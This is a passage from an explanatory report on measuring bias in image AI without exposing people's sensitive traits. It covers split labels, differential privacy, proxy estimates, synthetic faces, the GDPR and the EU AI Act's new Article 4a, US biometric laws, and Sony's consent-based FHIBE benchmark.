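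Two proposals from 2025 try to reduce the exposure of real records by using synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble them. In *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025), the auditor receives the real data, generates a synthetic version, deletes the original and tests all future models on the synthetic version. In *P2NIA* (2025), the company being audited releases a synthetic dataset that imitates its system's behaviour. The real records stay with the company, but the auditor has to trust data that the company produced about itself.

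Kilbertus and colleagues propose splitting every label between two parties so that neither can read it. The arithmetic works like a dial that counts from 0 to 99 and then starts again at 0. Suppose trans users have the label 1 and other users have the label 0. A trans user's browser picks a random number, say 37, and sends it to a regulator. It sends 64 to the developer, because 37 + 64 = 101, which is 1 on the dial. Either number alone is random and reveals nothing about her label. A second user, with the label 0, sends 82 to the regulator and 18 to the developer, and a third, with the label 1, sends 15 and 86. The regulator's three numbers add up to 134, or 34 on the dial, and the developer's add up to 168, or 68. Adding 34 and 68 gives 102, or 2 on the dial, which is the correct number of trans users. The real system uses a dial with 2⁶⁴ positions.

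This addition is useful for an image audit because a developer already knows which test photographs its detector got wrong. If the developer and the regulator each add up their numbers for those photographs and then combine the two totals, they learn how many of the errors involved trans people without learning anything about any one photograph. The regulator would have to refuse some requests, though, because a developer could ask for the total over 100 people and then over 99 of them, and the difference would be the missing person's label.

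Kilbertus and colleagues went further and trained models on split labels. On a laptop, checking whether a finished model was fair took less than a second, and training took between one minute and nearly two hours, depending on the dataset. The models were logistic regressions on tables with up to 62 columns, far smaller than image models. The method struggled with COMPAS, where the researchers protected seven sensitive traits at once, including one that only ten people in the training data had. The model tended to predict "no" for everyone.

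The arrangement also relies on the regulator and the developer not working together, because adding their two numbers reveals anyone's label. That is a strong assumption when the people being labelled mainly fear their own government.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy puts a limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. A program satisfies it if, for every possible result and every pair of datasets that differ by one person,

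P(result with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the person) + δ

The privacy parameter ε sets how strong the protection is, and smaller values protect more. The second parameter, δ, is a tiny allowance for failure and can be zero. At ε = 0.5, including someone in the data makes any result at most 1.65 times as likely as leaving them out. An attacker who started out 50 percent sure that a particular trans woman was in the data could become at most 62 percent sure. At ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which in theory allows near certainty.

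To publish a count this way, a developer adds a random number to it. The standard method draws that number from a distribution with a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 2.8 at ε = 0.5. The noise is the same size for every group, so it distorts error rates most in small groups, whose members it is meant to protect. A difference of 2.8 errors is 0.07 percentage points in a group of 4,000 but 7 points in a group of 40. A detector that missed 5 people out of 40 (12.5 percent) could easily appear to have missed 2 (5 percent) or 8 (20 percent).

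Repeated checks make this worse, because each one uses part of a total privacy budget. A developer who spreads ε = 0.5 evenly over ten monthly audits has 0.05 for each. The noise in each month's count then has a standard deviation of 28, so the count is useless for a group of 40.

Even without added noise, an error rate of 12.5 percent in a group of 40 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that auditors who compare such rates with a fixed threshold raise false alarms about small groups and overlook real gaps in large ones. He recommends using statistical tests that adapt to a group's size and calculating the smallest gap that auditors could detect with the data. With a group of 40, auditors will often have to report that their results are inconclusive.

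A company can also avoid gathering the labels in one place. In federated statistics, people's answers stay on their own devices, which send only their contributions to a total. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* explores combining this with differential privacy to check for bias across demographic groups. However, keeping the answers on people's devices doesn't make estimates for a group of 40 any more precise.

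Developers can apply the same principle while training a model. At each step, ordinary training computes a gradient for each example, which is the direction and distance that example would move the model. The private version shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, adds random noise and then moves the model by the average. With a limit of 1, an example with a gradient of length 3 keeps a third of its influence, and one with a gradient of length 12 keeps a twelfth. Unusual examples tend to have long gradients because the model has not yet learned to handle them.

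In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a program to guess gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned faces, taken from IBM's Diversity in Faces, and 500 darker-skinned faces from another dataset. Training with differential privacy reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. To examine the cause, they used images of handwritten digits, with the number of 8s cut to 500. An ordinary model recognised 97 percent of the 8s and 99 percent of the 2s. The private model still recognised 98 percent of the 2s but only 77 percent of the 8s. Shortening the gradients without adding noise reduced accuracy on the 8s only to 93 percent, so most of the loss in accuracy came from combining the two steps.

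Later researchers disagreed about whether careful tuning could prevent this. A 2023 study by de Oliveira and others suggested that private models needn't be less fair if developers choose training settings for the private model instead of copying them from an ordinary one. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a wider range of measures and settings, and found that tuning sometimes gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness but didn't reliably remove the unequal loss. Each round of tuning also leaks some private information. Two of the existing remedies need to know each person's group during training, so developers would again need the sensitive labels.

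*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) mathematically derives three causes of the unequal loss: differences in how strongly the groups' features show up in the data, the shortening of gradients, and unequal group sizes. More images would directly address only the unequal group sizes.

Rare examples are also the ones that most need protecting. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tests how well an attacker can detect a record planted in a set of coloured digits. A record from a minority group leaked at least ε = 1.145 (a factor of 3.1 in the definition above), and one from a majority group at least 0.043 (a factor of 1.04). The paper's defence removes easily memorised examples before training, but it removed more from minority groups, which made the model less accurate for them.

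### Guessing the labels

American lenders often estimate race from a surname and an address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose 60 percent of people with a certain surname are white and 40 percent are Black, and a neighbourhood is home to 1 in 1,000 of the country's white people and 4 in 1,000 of its Black people. For someone with that surname who lives there, the method gives white a weight of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and Black a weight of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The estimated probability that the person is Black is therefore 1.6/(0.6 + 1.6), or 73 percent. The equivalent for photographs is a program that estimates skin tone.

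Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. The detector in the earlier example missed 12 of 100 wheelchair users and 30 of 1,000 other people, a gap of nine points. Suppose a program guesses who uses a wheelchair, is right for 90 percent of each group, and makes mistakes unrelated to the detector's. It puts 190 people in the wheelchair group, 100 of them wrongly. The detector misses about 7.3 percent of that mixed group and 3.1 percent of everyone else, so the gap appears to be about four points. If the program tends to overlook the same wheelchair users that the detector misses, the gap could disappear.

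A more cautious approach is to calculate the range of gaps that the available facts allow, as *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) sets out to do for incomplete data. The range can be wide. If a developer knows only that the detector missed 42 of 1,100 people, and that 100 of the 1,100 use wheelchairs, the error rate for wheelchair users could be anything from 0 to 42 percent.

The people Andrus and colleagues interviewed mostly treated proxies as a reason to investigate further, not as a measurement. Some thought that estimating the share of women in a dataset, for example, was less intrusive than assigning a gender to each person. Guesses about someone's race can even be preferable when the question is how other users perceive it, because people discriminate based on what they see.

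Several practitioners ruled out inferring the most sensitive traits. One said their organisation wouldn't infer race or sexual orientation without fully informed consent. A program that reliably inferred orientation would also be the kind of detector that people fear in countries hostile to sexual minorities.

### Inventing the people

Synthetic faces can reduce the risk that a dataset exposes real people to arrest or blackmail, but they can also create false confidence. This is one of two objections that Cedric Whitney and Justin Norman raise in *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024). They examined a case in which a facial recognition test used synthetic faces, and argued that adding such faces can make a dataset look diverse without showing that the system works for real people. Biased image generators make this more likely. If a generator draws almost every disabled person in a wheelchair, a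 detector could pass a test on its pictures and still miss people who use crutches or have a prosthetic arm.

Their other objection concerns consent. A generator learns faces from photographs of real people, who may not have agreed. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models built with improperly obtained data. Synthetic data puts another step between those people and the final product, which makes it harder to show that a company used their pictures.

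A generator can also reproduce faces that it memorised in training. Differential privacy is the obvious protection, and Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, tested how much it reduces the usefulness of the generated faces. They trained a generator on 100,000 computer-rendered faces, then fine-tuned it with differential privacy on real ones, including faces from FairFace. They used the generated faces to train a program that predicts race, gender and age, and tested that program on real photographs. Its accuracy was 59 percent when the generator had no privacy protection, 34 percent at ε = 10 and 28 percent at ε = 1. By AUC, the program at ε = 1 did barely better than chance.

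At ε = 10, AUC generally fell more for the rarer groups in FairFace, with a correlation of −0.73 between a group's share of the data and its loss. But AUC also fell by more than 20 percent for people aged 20 to 29 and for Latino people, though each group made up over 15 percent of the images. At ε = 1 the pattern disappeared, probably because the faces had become almost useless for every group. A second dataset showed no such link at either setting, and recognition of glasses and neckties suffered badly there although both were fairly common. Archbold and colleagues suggest that noise more easily wipes out details confined to a small part of the image. If so, private generators would probably also lose hearing aids, which are smaller than glasses or neckties.

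### What each method still needs to know

All of these methods need some information about people, and a developer who wants to check the result also needs some real people whose group is known.

| Method | What somebody must still know | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Robust optimisation | A minimum size for the smallest group | The developer |
| Adversarial reweighting | Other details that hint at each person's group | The developer |
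| Trusted third party | Every person's label, or group totals from an official source | The third party |
| Labels split between two parties | Every person's label, in two unreadable parts | Nobody, unless the two parties cooperate |
| Noisy statistics | Every person's label, in groups large enough to outweigh the noise | Whoever does the counting, or nobody else if labels stay on people's own devices |
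| Private training | The training images, and group labels for some of the fairness remedies | The developer |
| Proxy estimates | Names, addresses or faces, and some true labels to check the guesses against | The developer, who then holds an inferred label for each person |
| Synthetic faces | Real photographs from which the generator can learn | Whoever trains the generator |

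## When does the law allow sensitive labels to be collected?

By default, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits organisations from collecting, storing, looking at or otherwise processing special category data. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* covers information about a person's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, genes, health, sex life and sexual orientation. It also covers biometric data, such as face measurements, when someone uses them to identify a particular person.

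This list covers labels for sexual orientation and most information about disability, which counts as health data, but it doesn't include gender identity. *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) pointed out that a 2015 draft didn't mention gender reassignment, which British equality law protects, and lawmakers left it out of the final text too. A label can still count if it reveals something on the list. The EU's highest court took this view in a case involving Meta, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The label "trans" may well reveal hormone treatment or surgery, so a careful developer would treat it as health data.

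Anyone who wants to process such data needs one of the GDPR's ten exceptions, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. The most obvious is explicit consent, which must be freely given, specific, unambiguous and opt-in, according to *What are the conditions for processing?* from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. Other exceptions cover data that people have clearly made public themselves, research with suitable safeguards, and a substantial public interest that a law recognises.

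The exception for public data covers only what people have disclosed about themselves, which limits its use for web scraping. A trans woman who posts her own transition video may have made her history public, but a man whose cousin posts a photograph of him and mentions that he is gay has not made his sexuality public. *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), a Dutch article on the conflict between anti-discrimination and privacy law, identifies five exceptions that might allow organisations to collect special category data. The public data exception is not among them, and according to the article all five must be read narrowly.

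*On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) describes the resulting dilemma, in which developers should check their systems for discrimination on the same traits they generally may not record. It also notes that breaches of the ban are not a leading reason for GDPR fines, possibly because of the exceptions.

### An exception for finding bias

The GDPR has no exception specifically for detecting bias. The EU created one in the AI Act, adopted in 2024. In the European Commission's 2021 draft, the exception covered only providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Providers are the companies that develop an AI system or put it on the market. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) observed that data brokers couldn't use the exception to collect sensitive data and sell the data to providers.

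The draft required "appropriate" safeguards without making clear who would decide what was appropriate. The European Parliament filled this gap in May 2023, according to slides by the legal scholar Marvin van Bekkum on the website of the French data protection authority, CNIL (2023). Parliament required developers to try anonymised or synthetic data first, banned them from passing sensitive data on, and made them document why they needed it. The final Act included similar conditions in Article 10(5).

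The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and replaced it with a new Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. Under Article 4a, the provider of a high-risk system may process special category data as far as is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
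- (b) The provider uses technical means to limit re-use of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- (c) It strictly controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
- (d) No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- (e) It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
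- (f) Its records explain why it strictly needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The second paragraph extends the exception to providers of all other AI systems and models, and to deployers (organisations that use a system in their work). They must meet the same six conditions, and the bias they are looking for must be likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The paragraph allows them to look for such bias but does not require it.

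Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Lawmakers made the exception available earlier so that companies could prepare.

### Testing a model on photographs of trans people

Suppose a European company sells a model that deletes sexually explicit pictures from social networks, and trans users complain that it also deletes ordinary photographs of them. To check this, the company wants to compare the model's error rates on photographs of trans people and of other people, so it needs pictures labelled "trans".

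The Act doesn't list content moderation as high-risk, so before July 2026 the company could not have used the exception. It now can, if the suspected bias is serious enough. The company has a reasonable argument that it is, because deleting someone's posts restricts their freedom of expression. That argument would be harder to make for an image generator that draws every trans person with purple hair, although that is a representational harm. Van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, writing about the earlier version of the exception in IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, doubt that lawmakers meant it to cover every possible bias.

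The company must then show that no other data would be good enough. A program that detects nudity relies mostly on bodies, so photographs with the faces cut out might work just as well. If they do, and nobody can recognise the people in them, the company is not allowed to use the labelled originals. Synthetic pictures are less likely to be good enough, because image generators often draw trans people as stereotypes, but the company still has to explain this in its records.

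The ban on access by others rules out much of what researchers normally do with test data. The company couldn't send the labelled pictures to a university, pay members of the public to check the labels, or publish the set as a benchmark. An outside auditor would probably count as another party too. It is less clear whether a cloud storage firm would, because Article 4a doesn't define "other parties". *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the conditions into a checklist for hiring software, advises developers to check that their cloud storage allows no outside access and to log who opened the data, when and why.

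Once the company has corrected the bias, it must delete the labels. It can keep the finding that the model wrongly deleted, say, 12 of 100 photographs, since this total does not identify anyone. But if a new version of the model appears a year later, the company may have to collect labels again. Deleting the labels may also not be enough, because if the pictures stay in a folder that contains only trans people, anyone who opens it can still learn that the people pictured are trans, as with the HRT Transgender Dataset.

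Deletion is probably the most valuable condition for the people in the photographs, because a police force can't demand a label that no longer exists. It also means Article 4a gives no basis for a lasting public dataset. Building one requires another exception, most likely the explicit consent of each person in it. People can withdraw that consent later, and in 2022 Xiang found little guidance on what that means for models derived from ones trained on their pictures.

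### What the data protection bodies changed

The Commission's original proposal for Article 4a, from November 2025, was looser than the final text. In January 2026, the EDPB (a board of national data protection regulators) and the EDPS (which supervises the EU's own institutions) responded to it in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported the wider exception in principle, arguing that a list of high-risk systems can never be complete and that undetected bias may harm more people than the processing needed to find it. But they feared abuse and asked for several changes.

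| Commission's proposal | What the two bodies asked for | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Processing must be "necessary" for high-risk systems, and "necessary and proportionate" for others | "Strictly necessary" for all systems | "Strictly necessary" for all systems |
| Covers all AI systems and models | For systems that are not high-risk, only bias with a sufficiently serious risk of harm | For those systems, only bias likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination |
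| No examples of systems outside the high-risk list that would justify it | Specific examples | One example: tools that score applications for public permits or licences |
| Unclear whether developers outside the high-risk list have a duty to look for bias | A clear statement either way | No duty |

Lawmakers therefore accepted most of the advice, but they did not adopt the phrase "sufficiently serious", and a "negative impact on fundamental rights" could cover a great deal. Companies also decide whether their own cases qualify, because Article 4a doesn't require a regulator's approval in advance. Ferrara warned that companies could interpret necessity in the Act's earlier version inconsistently and in their own interest, at the expense of data protection. A regulator can check the written reasons that condition (f) requires, but only if it asks to see them.

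### The ban on guessing traits from bodies

A separate part of the AI Act prohibits some of the detectors that a labelled dataset could help to build. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, the ban covers selling, introducing or using an AI system that sorts people individually into categories, based on their biometric data, to infer a trait on a fixed list. The listed traits are race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. A company that guessed users' sexual orientation from their photographs to target advertisements would break the law.

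Gender identity and disability are not on the list of banned inferences. The Commission treats systems that infer other traits on the GDPR's list as high-risk, so they are legal but must meet strict requirements. A program that guesses disability from a person's face or gait would presumably count as high-risk, because disability concerns health. A program that guesses who is trans might too, but the GDPR's list doesn't name gender identity either.

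The ban may also miss a detector that relies on what people wear. The Commission does not count sorting people by clothes or accessories, such as headscarves or crosses, as biometric categorisation. Critics of Wang and Kosinski's sexual orientation study argued that the classifier relied partly on glasses and grooming. If they were right, the maker of a similar program could argue that it falls partly outside the ban, even though the people it picked out would be in just as much danger.

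Developers may still label or filter biometric datasets that they acquired lawfully. The Commission explains that they may need labels to make sure that a dataset represents all groups, and that the Act may even require labelling. A program that estimates people's race could therefore be legal for balancing a set of training images but illegal for sorting customers. Its legality depends on how it is used, which a regulator can't determine by examining the program alone. A developer who scraped photographs in breach of the GDPR could not rely on the exception, because it covers only lawfully acquired datasets.

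The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, warns that designers may build systems that avoid naming a trait but have much the same effect. It also warns that some processing could be lawful under a GDPR exception such as consent but prohibited under the AI Act. Regulators have yet to explain how the two laws interact.

### American law protects faces more than labels

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Federal privacy rules cover particular fields, such as medical records, and states have filled some of the gaps. The best-known state law is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, under which people in Illinois sued IBM and Facebook. Before collecting someone's biometric data, a company must tell the person that it is doing so and for how long, and get written permission. It may not sell or profit from the data. Individuals can sue to enforce the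 law, which Xiang considers the main source of its power.

The law protects scans of "face geometry", and courts have decided that this includes the points a program marks on a face and the templates it uses to recognise faces. Texas and Washington have their own biometric laws. California's privacy law covers more, including images of faces and patterns of walking, but it mainly gives people the right to be told, to have their data deleted and to opt out of its sale. None of these laws requires proof that a company identified anybody.

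Illinois law also affects people elsewhere, because a company with a million unlabelled faces can't easily tell which belong to Illinois residents. Some companies instead avoid states with laws like this. In Illinois and Texas, Google switched off a feature that matched users' selfies with paintings, and Sony left some states out of its own image collection.

These laws and the GDPR protect different parts of the same record. In Illinois, a company needs a trans woman's permission to measure her face, but the biometric law doesn't stop it from writing "trans" beside her photograph if it takes no measurements. Under the GDPR, the label is probably special category data, but the photograph alone usually isn't. Some newer state laws also protect labels. Oregon's privacy law, in force since 2024, requires consent for sensitive data, which explicitly includes transgender or non-binary status.

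Some American anti-discrimination laws also restrict the collection of demographic data. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, limits what lenders may ask applicants, though its rules let them ask about race and sex to test their own compliance. In 2022 Xiang found that US lawmakers had done less than those in Europe to resolve the conflict between privacy and fairness.

### Should there be more exceptions?

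Xiang begins her case for exceptions by noting that companies can be sued under privacy law for collecting images without permission, but are much less likely to face legal trouble for a system that fails people with darker skin. She considers several ways to correct this imbalance.

The broadest exception would relax the consent rules for images that developers use to train and test a system, but keep those rules for images that the finished system processes. Developers could then build diverse datasets from public pictures, which Xiang thinks would help smaller companies compete. But people would lose control over what their pictures help to build, and copyright often wouldn't protect them. Xiang would keep full protection for images that companies' products collect in use, even when the companies train models on them, since the exception could otherwise become a route to surveillance.

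Another option is to apply biometric privacy rules only in sensitive fields such as policing, health care and employment. But developers often train one general model and adapt it for many purposes, so nobody knows when a picture is collected which field it will be used in. Xiang finds it more promising for the rules to consider how easily someone could identify the people in a dataset. Developers would then have a legal reason to blur faces and to store names and sensitive labels separately, although lawmakers would need to decide how much blurring is enough.

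Her narrowest proposal would let companies collect demographic data solely to audit their systems. The proposal is close to what Article 4a now allows, and she expects it to weaken privacy only slightly. She still ranks exceptions below other solutions, such as trusted third parties and designing systems with the people they affect, because exceptions involve the largest trade-offs.

Van Bekkum's slides list the arguments against an exception for bias testing: the data may leak, collecting it may make people more guarded, and someone may find an unforeseen use for it. Lawmakers can also widen an exception after it is introduced. The 2021 draft covered only providers of high-risk systems, and five years later the exception covers providers and deployers of AI systems and models in general. Lawmakers kept the safeguards when they widened it, but the Commission had proposed a weaker test of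 necessity, and a later amendment could bring that test back, though it could not recover labels that companies had already deleted.

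## What does it take to collect images and labels with real consent?

A lasting public set of labelled photographs usually needs the explicit consent of everyone in it, at least under EU law. Sony AI, a research arm of Sony, spent more than three years building one, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), and released it in November 2025 with a paper in *Nature*. Xiang, who wrote about people being seen and mis-seen, led the project. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), she recalled that her team had expected ethicists' advice to be fairly easy to put into practice.

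FHIBE has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). All were adults and were paid. They photographed themselves or sent in pictures they already had, and reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. Developers can use the set to check whether programs that find faces, trace bodies or match two pictures of one person work less well for some groups.

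### What it cost to ask

Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that Sony considered ten data vendors, companies that recruit people to supply or label data, and hired four. The vendors had to tell people that their pictures would be public and might turn up in deepfakes, fake profiles or political material. Everyone then signed a consent form that named Sony. An ethics board approved the project before collection began. The HRT Transgender Dataset had no such approval.

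Collecting the pictures cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal advice and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total was about $74 a picture, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. At the collection cost alone, about $30 a picture, a training set the size of MONET would cost more than $3 billion. A bigger project could negotiate lower prices, and training pictures don't need as many labels, but scraping would still be far cheaper.

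Some of the expense came from problems that can't be found by counting people. Julienne LaChance, a scientist on the project, said in Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025) that vendors met Sony's diversity targets for each trait separately. Their pictures showed people with many skin tones, but only the white people were swimming or doing yoga, while the others mostly stood in front of generic backdrops. Sony eventually hired its own specialists to inspect every batch.

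### What the labels record

| Information | Who supplied it | Could a quality checker change it? | What a user of FHIBE receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, pronouns, nationality, ancestry, natural skin tone | The person pictured | No | A label on each photograph |
| Apparent skin tone, hairstyle, pose | The person pictured | Yes | A label on each photograph |
| Disability, pregnancy, country of residence, height and weight | The person pictured | No | Totals only |
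| Outline of the body, position of the joints | Annotators | Yes | A label on each photograph |
| Name, email address, consent form | The person pictured | No | Nothing |

Xiang told AIhub that the team collected pronouns because people often state them publicly, whereas sex and gender identity reveal more about someone's history or biology. One passage of the datasheet lists gender identity and biological sex among the self-reported traits, but its detailed lists include pronouns and neither of the others. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, another member of the team, also describes pronouns as the substitute for them. None of the lists includes sexual orientation.

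FHIBE records people's pronouns, so a trans woman who uses "she" has the same label as any other woman. That label doesn't reveal that she is trans, but developers also can't use FHIBE to find out whether a program fails trans women. Non-binary people are easier to identify if they report other pronouns, and Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that pronouns could expose someone to discrimination in some countries. Participants could answer "prefer not to say" or choose whichever categories suited their circumstances. This may have kept some people safe, but it means the labels are most likely to be wrong for the people who would be in most danger if they answered honestly.

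Disability involves a similar trade-off. Participants could report a disability, but Sony publishes only totals, so a developer can't tell from the data which photographs show disabled people or calculate a performance gap for them. If a pedestrian detector missed wheelchair users four times as often as everyone else, a developer using FHIBE could discover this only by going through the pictures and marking the wheelchairs. Marking disabilities that aren't visible would mean guessing, and Sony forbids users to infer sensitive traits or group membership.

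In a companion document, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (2025), Hutiri and Hoag explain how Sony checked the labels. For age, pronouns or disability, it could look only for systematic errors. For visible features such as hair, it gave 70 sample photographs to every vendor, had each one label them three times, and compared the answers using

J = (labels that both workers chose) / (labels that either worker chose)

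If one worker marks someone's hair as black and brown and another marks it as black, J (the number of labels both chose divided by the number either chose) is 1/2. Sony generally wanted J above 0.75. But agreement between workers doesn't show that they agree with the person in the photograph. A checker could overrule that person's description of their skin tone, but couldn't change their answer on the separate label for natural skin tone.

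### What the photographs still give away

Reviewers also had to deal with bystanders in the background. The team used an image generator to replace their whole bodies with plausible scenery rather than simply blur their faces, because programs trained on whole bodies can re-identify people with blurred faces more often than chance, as Andrews and colleagues had pointed out. The team also removed number plates, prescriptions, street numbers and other identifying details, and replaced exact coordinates with a city and country.

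That last step weakens another protection. Sony withholds each person's country of residence, but users still get their nationality and the city where each picture was taken, which together will often reveal where the person lives. The set averages only about 24 people per country.

Each person also has an identifier that links all their pictures, about six for most people. Developers need it to test whether a program can match two photographs of the same face. But anyone who recognises a person in one picture can also use the identifier to find the others, along with all the labels.

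Hutiri and Hoag state that Sony cannot guarantee anonymity, and participants read about the risk before they signed. The datasheet compares that risk to posting pictures on social media. That comparison is reasonable for someone who already posts pictures under the same pronouns, but much less so for someone who has kept their pronouns private. The datasheet also rates the collection as "minimal risk" because taking a photograph is unlikely to hurt anyone, but for people who keep their pronouns private, the danger comes from publishing it.

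### Who could not take part

Sony excluded residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, more than a quarter of the US population. The datasheet gives no reason, but all four states have laws that protect biometric data. Sony also excluded people in mainland China and in countries under US sanctions.

All the project materials were in English, and participants had two tries to pass a language test by answering two of three multiple-choice questions correctly. If each question had four options, someone guessing at random would have about a 29 percent chance of passing within two tries. Some people who couldn't follow the consent form may therefore have passed. The English-only materials also excluded a much larger number of people who could have understood a translation.

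The vendors also turned away adults whose disability or illness might leave them unable to protect themselves from abuse or neglect. Andrews and colleagues, several of whom went on to build FHIBE, had recommended getting consent from a guardian, asking the person too in suitable language, and treating a refusal by either as final. Sony's rule was safer, but it leaves people with severe cognitive disabilities out of the test. Children are missing as well, because Xiang's team judged the privacy questions too complicated.

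Older people could take part but are under-represented. The vendors recruited online workers, and participants needed a reasonably modern digital camera or phone. Unusually, people with lighter skin are also somewhat under-represented.

### What the tests found

Sony used FHIBE to test programs that detect faces and people, locate joints and compare faces. It also tested CLIP and BLIP-2, a model that describes pictures and answers questions about them. *FHIBE*, an article by the team on a Springer Nature site, reports that models tended to work better for younger people and people with lighter skin, though this varied by model and task.

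Some models were less accurate for people who use "she", and the benchmark's detailed labels pointed to the greater variety of these people's hairstyles as one cause, according to Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI*. General models also tended to associate long hair with "she" and short hair with "he", Xiang said in Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing*. This association is a direct problem for trans and non-binary people, and for anyone else whose hair doesn't match the stereotype.

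The worst answers came from questions about people's lives. When the testers asked neutrally what someone did for a living, the models described some people as sex workers, drug dealers or thieves, more often for certain pronoun and ancestry groups. When they asked what crime a person had committed, toxic answers were sometimes more common for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use "he". The testers also found that a model linked African ancestry with rural settings, but their accounts differ on whether it was CLIP or BLIP-2.

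These accounts give the direction of each gap but not its size, which would be hard to measure for small groups anyway. Sony aimed for 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. If the groups were equal in size, each would have about 40 people and 206 photographs. Suppose a detector misses 10 percent of one group's photographs. If the photographs were independent, the standard error would be about 2.1 percentage points, and the true rate would probably lie between 6 and 14 percent. But a detector that misses someone in one photograph may well miss them in the next. If it always succeeded or always failed with a given person, only the number of people would count, so the standard error would be 4.7 points and the plausible range 1 to 19 percent. The real uncertainty is somewhere in between, and it is greatest for older people, for whom the models did worse and the benchmark has the fewest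 examples.

FHIBE is better for comparing broad groups, such as older and younger people, than narrow combinations of traits. Sony AI mentions 1,234 finer groups, which would average fewer than two people each if everyone belonged to only one.

### Why it can't fill the gap in training data

Developers may not train models on FHIBE, except to build tools that detect or reduce bias. Xiang told AIhub that her team didn't want anyone to use the labels to build race or gender classifiers. It is unclear whether the exception would let a company fine-tune its own face detector on the photographs, much as Daneshjou and colleagues fine-tuned models on a few hundred pictures of skin disease.

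Even without the rule, 10,318 pictures would add little to a training set of millions. Xiang has acknowledged that FHIBE doesn't solve the problem of companies scraping training data without consent. A developer who finds that a model fails older people with dark skin still has to find more pictures of them elsewhere.

Sony also bars people from using FHIBE to evaluate tools for law enforcement, for sorting people by biometric traits, or for certain high-risk uses in education, work and immigration. These rules avoid helping companies improve surveillance, but they also forbid using FHIBE to repeat the Gender Shades audit of programs that guess gender, or to test the kind of police system that led to Nijeer Parks's arrest.

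### Taking a picture back

A participant who changes their mind can write to Sony, which checks their identity, deletes their data and issues a new version of the dataset without it. Sony then emails everyone who downloaded the old version and tells them to delete it. Sony can reach them because users have to register before they download. Participants who withdraw keep their payment, but they agree in advance that withdrawal won't affect software or publications that others have already produced with their data.

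Sony used the same process on a larger scale in 2026, when it moved FHIBE to Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform. Sony's *Website Terms of Use* (2026), updated on October 8, ended all earlier licences and required everyone who had downloaded the dataset to delete every copy. By contrast, the HRT Transgender Dataset's makers never asked recipients to delete anything.

It is still a legal instruction, not a technical one. Sony records who downloaded the photographs but doesn't track what they do with them. A company with lawyers will probably comply, but someone who gave a false name or received a copy from a colleague may never see the email.

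Letting people withdraw also creates privacy risks. Anyone who keeps an old copy of the dataset can compare it with the new one and see who left, which could draw attention to the people with most to fear. To honour a request, Sony also has to be able to link a name to a set of photographs. It keeps the unpublished raw data on a server in the United States, presumably including the answers about disability and pregnancy, so someone could obtain information that the public can't see through theft or a court order.

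Images collected with consent for one purpose can be used for another, even by people with good intentions and without anyone breaking into a system. The researchers behind JAFFE, CK and FERET, three older sets of face images, had obtained consent under specific terms of use. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) objects that the makers of an exhibition criticising AI datasets showed pictures from all three without permission. They also used one of the faces as their website's icon, so it appeared automatically whenever someone shared a link on social media.

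Not publishing a dataset is the surest way to keep withdrawal meaningful. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected chat histories from people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who uploaded years of their own conversations for a fixed fee. The researchers decided against releasing the conversations because the events people described could identify them even without names, and because participants had agreed to research, not publication. This means outsiders can't check the results or reuse the data. A benchmark like FHIBE would lose much of its value if it were unpublished, since its purpose is to let any developer test a model.

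### Are people free to refuse when they are paid?

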